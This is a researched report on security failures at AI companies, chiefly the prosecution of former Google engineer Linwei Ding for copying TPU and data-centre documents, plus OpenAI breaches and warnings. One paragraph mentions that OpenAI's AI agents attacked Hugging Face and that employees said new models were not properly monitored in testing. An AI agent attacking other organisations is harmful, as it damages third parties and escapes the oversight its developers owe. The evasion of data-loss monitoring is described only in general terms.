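The Reuters report of November 2026 suggests that Aschenbrenner was far from the only employee worried about security. Five people told the agency that employees had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Their main complaint was that access to internal information was too broad. Most of the company's code was in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could read details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity used to offer some protection, but an AI agent can now search it.

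OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain model weights. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. If this is right, an intruder today would find less than one could have in 2023. However, these are the company's own claims, and they are still hard to check from outside.

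In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems under the company's bug bounty programme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, they started from OpenAI's public user forum, where they uploaded a malicious profile picture that let them run their own code on the forum's server. A flaw in the login system shared by OpenAI's services then let them impersonate an employee whose account was connected to the company's private code. They stopped there and said they had not studied or downloaded any of the code.

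This was a different forum with a different flaw, so it doesn't show how far the 2023 intruder could have gone. It does show that a forum breach can't be assumed to be minor until somebody has checked what the forum connects to. OpenAI reportedly fixed its side within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. The researchers made the break-in public eight weeks later, on 18 September. In early November OpenAI raised its rewards to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to a company post cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

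The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a Times article, reports that months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees' concern differed from Aschenbrenner's, but they too had raised it inside the company first.

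In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, charged with planting it. According to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. OpenAI could have found the searches in its own logs, but establishing the contact with the royal would have been much harder without federal investigators. The charge is an allegation, and Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

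## How Google's AI chip secrets were taken and how the case became public

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential documents about the company's AI data centres while working for one Chinese start-up and then founding another. Google reported him to the FBI, whereas OpenAI, according to the Times's two sources, did not report its forum breach to the bureau. A federal indictment made the theft public two months after Google's report. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions and left the others in place, NDTV Profit reports.

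### A second job in China

Ding joined Google in May 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), he worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips Google buys from another company, run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software. The fullest account of what he did next is The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), which draws on his trial.

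Ding had kept many notes on his work laptop since his first day. In 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies without much success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience in GPU research and development. In May 2022 he spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. On 21 May he converted 129 of his notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. He uploaded more in June and July, nearly 600 documents in all. In June Yuan offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800.

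That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Moma, Google's internal network. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. Asked about confidentiality, he said it covered documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job, The Wire China reports. Many engineers would roughly agree, though the law can also protect a secret that someone has memorised. Ding, however, still worked at Google and had already copied hundreds of documents.

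Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. After ChatGPT came out, he and Yuan planned to buy a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia's, and build a supercomputer for training language models. They approached several large investment firms in April. One wanted more detail on how the system would work, but none invested. A prosecutor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents whenever investors asked for technical details. The timing is consistent with that argument, but prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the documents to anyone.

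Ding left Rongshu in late April and made the last of these uploads on 2 May. By the end of May he was applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, as head of his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and gave an email address he had set up himself. The day before MiraclePlus was due to phone the reference, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him and later took a 7% stake in Zhisuan.

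On 24 November 2023, Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. On one slide, he claimed to have developed Google's platform for tens of thousands of chips and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it" for China.

### What was in the documents

Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and builds custom machines around both TPUs and GPUs. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced the first one, Ding took documents about nearly every level of this system:

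- the parts of the TPU, including its main processor, its access to memory and its links to other chips
- the machines and larger systems that hold TPUs and GPUs
- the software that lets chips communicate and divides work among thousands of them
- the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor and moves data with little delay.

The documents about communication could be as valuable as the chip designs. A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so thousands of chips each work on a part and repeatedly exchange results. Suppose one step of training takes $W$ seconds of work on a single chip. If $n$ chips share the work equally and then spend $c$ seconds exchanging results, the step takes

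$$t = \frac{W}{n} + c$$

In an invented example, a training step that would take one chip 10,000 seconds to calculate takes 10,000 chips one second. If the chips need another second to exchange results, they are idle half the time. Cutting the exchange to a tenth of a second shortens the step from 2 seconds to 1.1, which makes training about 80% faster with the same chips. Real systems overlap some of the calculation with the exchange, but the example shows why a company that can buy chips might still want Google's notes on connecting them.

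Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to develop. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from them. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer compared the documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle and argued that the value came from the billions Google had spent on building.

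The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, because a competitor could save years of false starts and still be unable to copy the system. The benefit would also have depended on the competitor. Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees and one part-time besides Ding, could not have produced a TPU. It could probably have made more use of the documents on GPUs and networking, since Ding's earlier plan with Yuan relied on chips they could buy. A large chip designer would have learned more from the TPU documents. Some of the material might not have transferred well to any other company, because Google builds so much of its infrastructure itself. One prospective employer had doubts about Ding for the same reason.

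### Why the reported numbers differ

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first personal account, according to the March 2024 indictment |
| Over 1,000 files | Confidential files in the same account, according to the February 2025 indictment |
| Over 1,200 documents | Everything he uploaded, as reported from the trial |
| About 14,000 pages | The total length of those documents |
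| 2,425 pages | Pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 105 documents | Documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

The counts of 500 and 1,000 files refer to the same theft. Both indictments describe the same account and the same uploads, from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, so the number probably rose because investigators had gone through more of the material. The "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* is almost certainly the 2,425 pages, rounded down.

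Some news reports mixed up the units. The alleged trade secrets were in 105 documents totaling 2,425 pages, about 17% of the 14,000 pages. Infobae reported that 105 of the 14,000 pages contained trade secrets, which would be less than 1%. Bloomberg Government's article on the opening of the trial reported 14,000 files, which was almost certainly a mistake for pages.

The figure of 105 documents comes from the prosecutors' allegations, and they proved fewer. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026) quotes a defence motion that counts 112 alleged secrets and says the jury found 97 of them unproven. It is unclear why the motion's count is seven higher.

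### How Google missed the uploads

Google used software to log transfers from its network and flag suspicious ones. Ding copied text and screenshots from internal pages into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed information the software relied on, such as the author's identity and the folder a document came from. Without that information, a chip specification would have been hard for the software to distinguish from Ding's other notes.

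The volume of data also made the search harder. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so wrongly flagging even one in 10,000 would give analysts 600 false alarms to check. But the missing labels don't fully explain the failure, because an employee who sends 129 PDFs to a personal account in a day stands out whatever the files contain.

Google first became suspicious in December 2023. On 2 December Ding, who was in China again, uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time (1 a.m. in China). Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and was not leaving. He signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, stating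 that he had deleted all copies of non-public Google information. Fuller then closed the case.

That same day, an intern scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his office building in California, as she had on 4 and 6 December. Ding had asked her to make it look as if he was at work. Google had an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and computer were in different places, but the company did not catch the mismatch. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google told them to return to the office. If so, the alert may have gone off too often for harmless reasons to be of much use.

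Nobody seems to have looked through Ding's earlier uploads at this point. He resigned on 26 December, and the Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before that. He therefore downloaded them after signing the affidavit that said he no longer had any copies.

### From the tip to the FBI

On the night of 28 December, someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. The person's identity is not public. MiraclePlus had published a summary of the presentation, including Ding's claims about Google, more than a month earlier, so anyone searching for his name in Chinese might have found it.

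Google cut off his network access about an hour after the tip. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. Deleting them did little to hide the theft, because Google had logs of his uploads. It searched the logs on or about 29 December and found the transfers from 2022 and 2023. On 4 January security staff collected his laptop and phone from his home, and on 5 January Google referred the case to the FBI.

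Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. At about 6 a.m. on 6 January, 18 police officers and FBI agents came to search his home, according to the *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They seized his devices and his passport. A week later, the FBI used a second warrant to search his two personal accounts, where it found the files.

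| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| First upload (21 May 2022) to the interview about the December upload (8 December 2023) | 566 |
| First upload to discovery of the main theft (29 December 2023) | 587 |
| Discovery of the main theft to FBI referral (5 January 2024) | 7 |
| Discovery of the main theft to indictment (5 March 2024) | 67 |

Google took about 19 months to discover the theft and a week to report it. The disclosure delay was 68 days, from that discovery until the court unsealed the indictment on 6 March. It was 89 days if Google already "knew" when it questioned Ding about the 66 files. Either is much shorter than OpenAI's delay of at least fourteen months. But even the newest of the 2022–23 uploads was almost eight months old when Google discovered the main theft, so Ding would have had plenty of time to pass the files on if he had wanted to.

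The three weeks between the interview and the discovery may have helped the FBI. Ding was in China during the interview, which Google didn't know. If Fuller had found all the uploads by then and confronted him, Ding might well have stayed there. Instead, he thought the matter was settled and came back to California for what was supposed to be a short trip.

Google chose to inform the FBI, but the government told the public, so the disclosure was neither clearly voluntary nor clearly forced. Google had a good reason to keep quiet at first, since an announcement could have warned Ding. That reason was much weaker after 18 officers entered his house on 6 January, though investigators might still have wanted to keep the case from his contacts in China.

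### What the indictment disclosed

Police arrested Ding at home on 6 March, and Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the charges that afternoon at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco. The indictment lists the dates of the uploads, describes how Ding copied the files and the badge trick, and quotes the affidavit. The Justice Department's announcement, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, adds that his method allegedly evaded Google's systems for preventing data loss.

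Another company's security team could use the indictment to look for bulk uploads of PDFs to personal accounts, compare badge records with network locations, and search an employee's older transfers before accepting a promise of deletion. A would-be thief could learn from it too, but copying text into a notes app is a simple technique.

The indictment does not explain why Google's software missed the files or what happened to the badge alert. Prosecutors had a legal reason to leave this out, since they needed to show that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The indictment lists those measures, including guards, cameras, access badges, training and network monitoring. It also says Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them, but at the trial, Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents.

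The first indictment describes the stolen material in one line per charge, such as "Chip architecture and software design specifications for TPU version 6". That line revealed that a sixth version was in development two months before Google announced it, but competitors would have assumed that anyway. The 2025 indictment omits the version numbers and groups the material into seven categories. It names the main parts of the TPU but gives no details an engineer could use to build one.

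### How courts protect trade secrets

Criminal trials in the US are normally public, and defendants have a right to see much of the evidence against them. Either could make a trade secret public, which would end its legal protection. A company might therefore prefer not to report a theft. *Your Secrets Are Safe With Us*, a 2015 article by federal prosecutors Levine and Flowers, explains how the law tries to prevent this.

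The main provision, section 1835 of the federal criminal code, requires the court to make whatever orders are necessary and appropriate to keep trade secrets confidential. If a judge orders the release of a secret, prosecutors can appeal immediately, before the trial ends. A more general rule of criminal procedure also allows judges to limit what prosecutors must hand over to the defence.

In practice, the court issues a protective order, which is essentially a confidentiality agreement that the court can enforce. Defence lawyers may have to read the documents in a government office or on a secured computer, and return or destroy them afterwards. Prosecutors can ask to vet the defence's experts, who may work for the victim's competitors.

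The order can also apply to the defendant. In March 2025 prosecutors opposed Ding's request to change it so that he could see the documents in his own case, arguing that he might still steal Google's secrets, according to MLex's *US says Google still at risk of AI trade secret theft* (2025). The argument had some basis, because the FBI had seized his devices and he might no longer have had copies. But the restriction made his defence harder, because Ding knew the technology better than his lawyers did and could have pointed out which details Google had already published in patents.

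During a trial, witnesses can describe a secret in general terms, and the court can seal exhibits, black out parts of them or turn the screens away from the public. It can also briefly close the courtroom. In one eight-day trial in 2010, the judge closed it seven times, mostly for 20 minutes or less.

Prosecutors can sometimes avoid revealing the secret by charging only an attempt or a conspiracy, because they then have to prove that the defendant believed the information was secret, not that it was. They charged Ding with completed theft, so they had to prove that the documents contained real secrets, and the jury had to mark which ones qualified.

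Levine and Flowers wrote that, as far as they could tell, no federal case had made a trade secret public since Congress passed the law in 1996. Their claim covers only the years to 2015, and their article was meant to persuade companies to report thefts. Even so, the protections look strong, but they don't protect a company from embarrassment. The jury in Ding's case heard in open court that Google had closed its first investigation after he signed a form, and the defence showed that Google had labelled a cartoon "Confidential". A company deciding whether to call the FBI probably has more reason to worry about that kind of evidence becoming public than about its chip designs being revealed.

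### What Google's own report might have contained

The indictment doesn't explain why Google's monitoring failed, what Google has changed since, or whether the theft put its cloud customers at risk. An incident report from Google, like the one OpenAI published on its ChatGPT bug, would ideally have covered these points, though it would probably have left out Ding's name and his business plans.

However, Google would have been unlikely to publish the text of a worthless affidavit voluntarily. It also had less evidence than the FBI, which had a warrant for Ding's accounts and could seize the devices in his home. Prosecutors expected to have to prove their claims to a jury, whereas companies can publish an incident report without anyone outside checking it.

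Google could have published its own report alongside the indictment. Prosecutors might have objected, because admitting that the safeguards had failed would have helped Ding argue that they were never reasonable. Other companies had to wait for the trial to learn why Ding's copying had worked. A Google security manager testified about it on 13 January 2026, 22 months after the indictment became public, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

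## The Google case in court: conviction, partial acquittal and sanctions

The March 2024 indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. Eleven months later, the Justice Department obtained a superseding indictment with fourteen counts. It sorts the documents into seven categories and charges Ding with one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each. The espionage counts drew most of the attention but failed.

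### What prosecutors had to prove

Theft of trade secrets is a crime under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, and economic espionage under section 1831. Both require a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information, and it must be valuable because competitors neither know it nor can easily find it out by proper means. Both sections also cover the same acts, including taking, copying, uploading or downloading the secret without authorization, and possessing it while knowing that somebody stole it. They differ mainly in what the defendant must have had in mind:

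| | Theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must intend it or know of it | Not required |
| Maximum per count | 10 years, $250,000 | 15 years, $5 million |

The bodies in the right-hand column are "foreign instrumentalities", meaning organisations that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A private start-up doesn't qualify just because it is based in China. Prosecutors could therefore prove theft by showing that Ding wanted to help himself or his own company, but to prove espionage they had to show that he meant to help the Chinese state or knew that his actions would.

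Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in 2025. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that the law has no such requirement and that the word "espionage" in its title doesn't add one. But at a hearing that April, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reports. After the trial, Ding's lawyers sought a new one, arguing that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected that claim in June 2026 (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

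### Can 160,000 people share a secret?

At the trial, Ding's lawyers focused more on whether the documents were secret than on whether he had copied them. Lora Krsulich told the jury that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's employee rules into criminal law, and that being a bad employee is not a crime, Bloomberg Government reports. In his closing argument on 28 January, her colleague Grant Fondo pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published some of the information in patents. Bloomberg Government quoted him as saying that nobody at Google seemed to understand its system of confidentiality labels.

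The point about patents is the strongest of these because published information can't be a secret. But a patent rarely includes everything an engineer needs to build and run what it describes, so an internal document on the same subject may still contain secrets.

The number of employees is a weaker argument. The law requires reasonable measures and sets no limit on how many people may know a secret. Google's employees owed it confidentiality and needed an account to read the documents, and competitors had no access. If a large workforce were enough to end protection, the biggest companies could hardly own any secrets that their engineers use.

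Missing or inconsistent labels matter more, since a label shows employees what not to take. These gaps would have helped Ding more if he had acted as though he thought he could freely copy the documents, but he moved them through a notes app and signed a false statement that he had deleted his copies.

Fondo also argued that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The theft law requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner, but it doesn't require any of those acts. The lack of any transfer is therefore relevant mainly as evidence about what Ding intended.

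By the defence's count, the jury found only 15 of the alleged secrets proven, or about two per category. The jury gave no reasons on the verdict form, so it is unclear whether wide access was why it did not find the other 97 proven.

A company that shares its designs widely can therefore still get a conviction, at least in Chhabria's court. But a defence lawyer is likely to show the jury the company's access lists and labelling mistakes, and only a fraction of the material it called secret may hold up. Labelling fewer documents, but consistently, would probably help more than marking everything "Confidential".

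Wide access is a bigger problem for preventing theft than for prosecuting it. As with LLaMA's many recipients, the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance per year of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 15% with 160,000 employees and 0.16% with 1,600. Restricting access also slows engineers, who work faster when they can read each other's designs, so a company would want to save the strictest limits for the documents most useful to a competitor.

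### The verdict

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). That is less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents, so the jurors can't have studied them all closely. They may not have needed to, if proving one secret in a category was enough to convict him on that category's counts.

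The government publicised the espionage part heavily. The Justice Department announced that Ding had stolen thousands of pages for the benefit of the People's Republic of China, a description that stood for nearly seven months. The FBI repeated the claim on X the following Monday, as did news outlets including Axios, in *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

### What did Ding intend when he copied the files?

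In February Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to overturn the convictions or order a new trial. A judge can set aside a guilty verdict if no rational jury could have reached it, even when the evidence is read in the way most favourable to the prosecution. Judges rarely do this, because weighing evidence is the jury's job.

The difficulty for the espionage counts was the order of events:

| Period | What happened |
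|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding uploaded the documents to his personal account |
| September and October 2023 | He showed an interest in working with Chinese state bodies |
| November 2023 | He advertised his relationships with such bodies |
| December 2023 | He downloaded the documents to his own laptop |

Around the end of 2023 Ding also applied to a government-backed programme that attracts technology specialists to China. All of this is decent evidence that he wanted to work with the state by then. But a defendant must have the required intention when he commits the crime, and the uploads had ended about four months before September. The indictment dates the last upload to 2 May 2023, a few days after the period in the table ends, but this doesn't affect the argument.

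Prosecutors tried to close the gap in two ways, one of which was to argue that Ding had planned it all along. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that at a hearing in May, prosecutor Casey Boome said it would be remarkable to hold that no rational juror could think Ding already intended what he did a few months later. Chhabria called that "too great a leap". In June, Boome went further and argued that Ding could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022.

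The history of Ding's business makes that hard to believe. In May 2022 he didn't yet have a job offer from Rongshu, and he worked with that company until late April 2023. The evidence about the state concerns Zhisuan, which he promoted only after that. Boome's argument is more plausible for the uploads of April 2023, when Ding was about to start his own company and might have expected the state to be a customer. But that possibility falls well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

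The prosecutors' other argument relied on the downloads of December 2023. By then there was plenty of evidence of Ding's interest in the state, so if the downloads were a theft, he had the intention when he committed it. Chhabria doubted that the downloads were a theft, because Ding had already stolen the documents and was only moving them to another device. The wording of the law supports the prosecutors more than his remark suggests, since it lists downloading and knowing possession separately from taking.

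His second objection, which was harder to answer, was that prosecutors had never presented the downloads to the jury as a theft. He raised it at the June hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Fondo said the prosecutors could have fixed this with a few sentences at the trial. Prosecutors had also changed their account of the downloads. In May one called the uploads and downloads two separate instances of the same crime, and in June another described a single continuing crime committed by different means.

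Chhabria ruled in two steps, first upholding the theft convictions on 29 June. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). For theft, it is enough that Ding wanted to benefit himself, even if Zhisuan hardly existed for most of the time he was uploading them.

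On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that a rational jury could not have concluded beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023 that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). Adams and Brown (2026), two defence lawyers, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of such intent. That makes sense when prosecutors rely on a long-term plan, because a defendant who improvises is less likely to have had one.

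Some reports misdescribed what prosecutors had failed to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says they never proved that Ding was working for China, but Chhabria had already ruled in 2025 that they didn't have to. Ding could have been guilty of espionage without ever speaking to an official, if he had copied the files to help the Chinese state. The judge did not find that Ding lacked this intent in late 2023.

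A conspiracy charge might have avoided the problem. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2024) upheld a jury's conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and rejected his claim that the evidence was insufficient. The crime in a conspiracy is the agreement, so evidence from any point while it lasted can count. To convict Ding of conspiracy, though, prosecutors would have had to prove that he had a partner who had agreed to help the state.

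### A year in prison, minus one day

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Mint, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reports that Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, probably by mistake.

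Before the sentencing, news reports mostly gave the maximum penalties, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) does. The maximum for seven theft counts at ten years each is 70 years, but a sentence that long was never realistic. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives Ding's recommended range as zero to six months. In federal theft cases, this range rises steeply with the owner's loss, so such a low range suggests that the court attributed little or no proven loss to the theft. Restitution is calculated separately, and the $189,000 may well be what Google spent on its investigation.

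The defence asked for three months of home confinement, saying that Ding was the main caregiver for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan was defunct, and that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. It also argued that the publicity was enough to deter others. Chhabria thought that a sentence without prison would neither reflect the seriousness of the crime nor deter Ding or anyone else. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", which is hard to reconcile with his August ruling that it was "disorganized" unless he was describing different parts of it. Ding copied material methodically for almost a year, but his attempts to use it were chaotic.

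The missing day could affect both Ding's release date and his risk of deportation. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days a year off for good conduct, but only on sentences longer than a year. With a sentence of a year and a day, Ding could therefore have left prison about seven weeks earlier. But US immigration law can treat a theft sentence of one year or more as an aggravated felony, which makes it very hard for a permanent resident like Ding to fight deportation. He still faces possible removal, and no report says whether Chhabria chose the length with this in mind.

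Ding's sentence was light compared with those in other cases. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, received 46 months and a $100,000 fine after pleading guilty to one count, the US Department of Justice announced. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, received 87 months for selling hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Both had stolen material of direct military or intelligence use, and Williams had sold it for cryptocurrency. No evidence showed that Ding's documents reached anyone else. The comparison therefore shows that the court thought much less was at stake than the January announcements implied, but not that Chhabria was unusually lenient.

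### Two appeals

The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Both appeals were still pending in late October 2026.

The standard for the government's appeal seems less demanding than The Next Web says, because the appeals judges will examine the evidence afresh and must read it in the way most favourable to the verdict. If they disagree with Chhabria, they can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial, and he would then have to sentence Ding again. But the government still has to show that Ding had the required intent at the relevant time, and it cannot introduce new evidence on appeal.

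Ding's appeal could matter more to other companies. If he revives the argument about 160,000 employees and succeeds, the espionage counts will fail too, because they also require a trade secret. A decision against him would make it easier for companies with open internal systems to rely on criminal law.

### Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the incubator that had accepted it) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. The act covers foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of US trade secrets, those who gave significant support to the theft, and companies that such people own or control. The theft must have contributed to a significant threat to US national security,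 foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to lead to one.

The act requires the government to impose at least five of twelve listed measures on a sanctioned company. The list includes freezing its property, blocking its banking and foreign-exchange transactions, prohibiting US investment in it and keeping its officers out of the United States. King & Spalding reports that the government first used the act in February 2026, against the Russian broker that bought Williams's tools. Both uses of the act followed criminal prosecutions, which had already put much of the evidence on record.

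The espionage acquittal did not prevent the sanctions, because the act does not require that a foreign government benefit. The act also leaves the decision to the president, so the State Department did not have to persuade a jury. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's statement about Zhisuan, which concerned theft on or after 5 January 2023, the day the act became law. Ding had uploaded nearly 600 of his 1,255 documents in the summer of 2022, so the sanctions can be based only on later uploads or on what Zhisuan gained from the theft afterwards.

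Zhisuan was already defunct, so the sanctions will mostly affect MiraclePlus. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, founded MiraclePlus after the US incubator Y Combinator dropped its plans for China. The firm has backed several promising start-ups, including the robot maker AgiBot, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for an ownership stake. MiraclePlus denies investing. It said the US government hadn't contacted it beforehand and that it was trying to get the sanctions lifted. Both accounts could be true if, for example, MiraclePlus took a stake but never paid for it, or if an affiliate held the shares. The accounts could be checked against company records and bank transfers, but neither side has published any.

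Even if MiraclePlus did pay, the timing raises a question much like the one that defeated the espionage charges. Ding applied to the incubator in late May 2023, after the last upload, so its money can't have helped him copy the files, though it could have helped Zhisuan profit from them. The State Department would also need to explain how the theft became a significant threat when the company behind it had about four staff, attracted little money and closed.

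China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" on 20 October and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said that Chinese achievements in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. Nobody is known to have built anything from the documents in the Ding case, so the case is not evidence that any particular Chinese system relied on stolen secrets.

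### What the prosecution achieved

Chhabria did not sentence Ding until almost 30 months after his arrest and more than four years after the first upload. The prison term is short, but Ding has also lost his career and may lose his right to live in the United States.

The trial also produced testimony that was given under oath and challenged by the opposing side, which no company statement could offer. Google's security staff had to explain how they missed the uploads, and prosecutors had to prove each secret separately. The government began the trial with 14 counts and 105 documents, but by the end of August it had seven counts and, on the defence's figures, about 15 proven secrets. Because the remaining claims were tested in court, they are more reliable than the indictment was.

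On the present record, the espionage charges did more harm than good. They helped make the case famous, but they took up two further hearings after the trial, during which the sentencing moved from 14 July to 1 September. People who read only the January headlines will still think that a court found Ding to be a Chinese spy. The sanctions did not depend on the espionage charges, and prosecuting theft alone would have secured the convictions that now stand. This assessment will look too harsh if the government wins its appeal.

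On 13 July, the same US attorney's office dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, in a way that prevents new charges, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Anyone judging the risk of an espionage conviction would have seen two setbacks for prosecutors within six weeks.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the prosecution deterred other thieves. The Justice Department presented the verdict as a message that such theft would not go unpunished, but offered no evidence that anyone had changed their behaviour. The arrest of the OpenAI engineer Alfozan in October 2026 suggests, if the charges are true, that the case did not deter everyone, but one arrest can't show how many people it did deter.

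Better evidence would have to come from the companies. They could compare the number of suspicious transfers to personal accounts before and after Ding's arrest, ideally with separate figures for departing employees. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because many companies probably improved their monitoring after reading the indictment, so a rise in detected transfers could reflect better detection rather than more theft. Thieves could also have learned from the indictment to use a less visible method, which would lower the count.

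The length of a sentence may not matter much for deterrence. By a rough calculation, an engineer who sees a 10% chance of conviction faces an average of 36 days in prison at Ding's sentence and about 140 days at Gong's. Raising the chance of conviction to 40% at Ding's sentence would have about the same effect as imposing Gong's. People don't calculate like this, but criminologists generally find that would-be offenders respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Ding's case was a weak deterrent in that respect, because Google took 19 months to discover the main theft and did so only after an outside tip.

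## Breaches and exposures at Anthropic, Hugging Face and Fireworks AI in 2026

As in Google's case, outsiders helped reveal several incidents in 2026. Journalists told Anthropic that anyone could download its unpublished files, and less than a month later Bloomberg reported that strangers were using a model the company had withheld from the public. OpenAI seems to have learned from a Hugging Face notice that its own AI agents had attacked another company. Fireworks AI's customers relied on the company to tell them that intruders had reached their data.

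### The drafts about Claude Mythos

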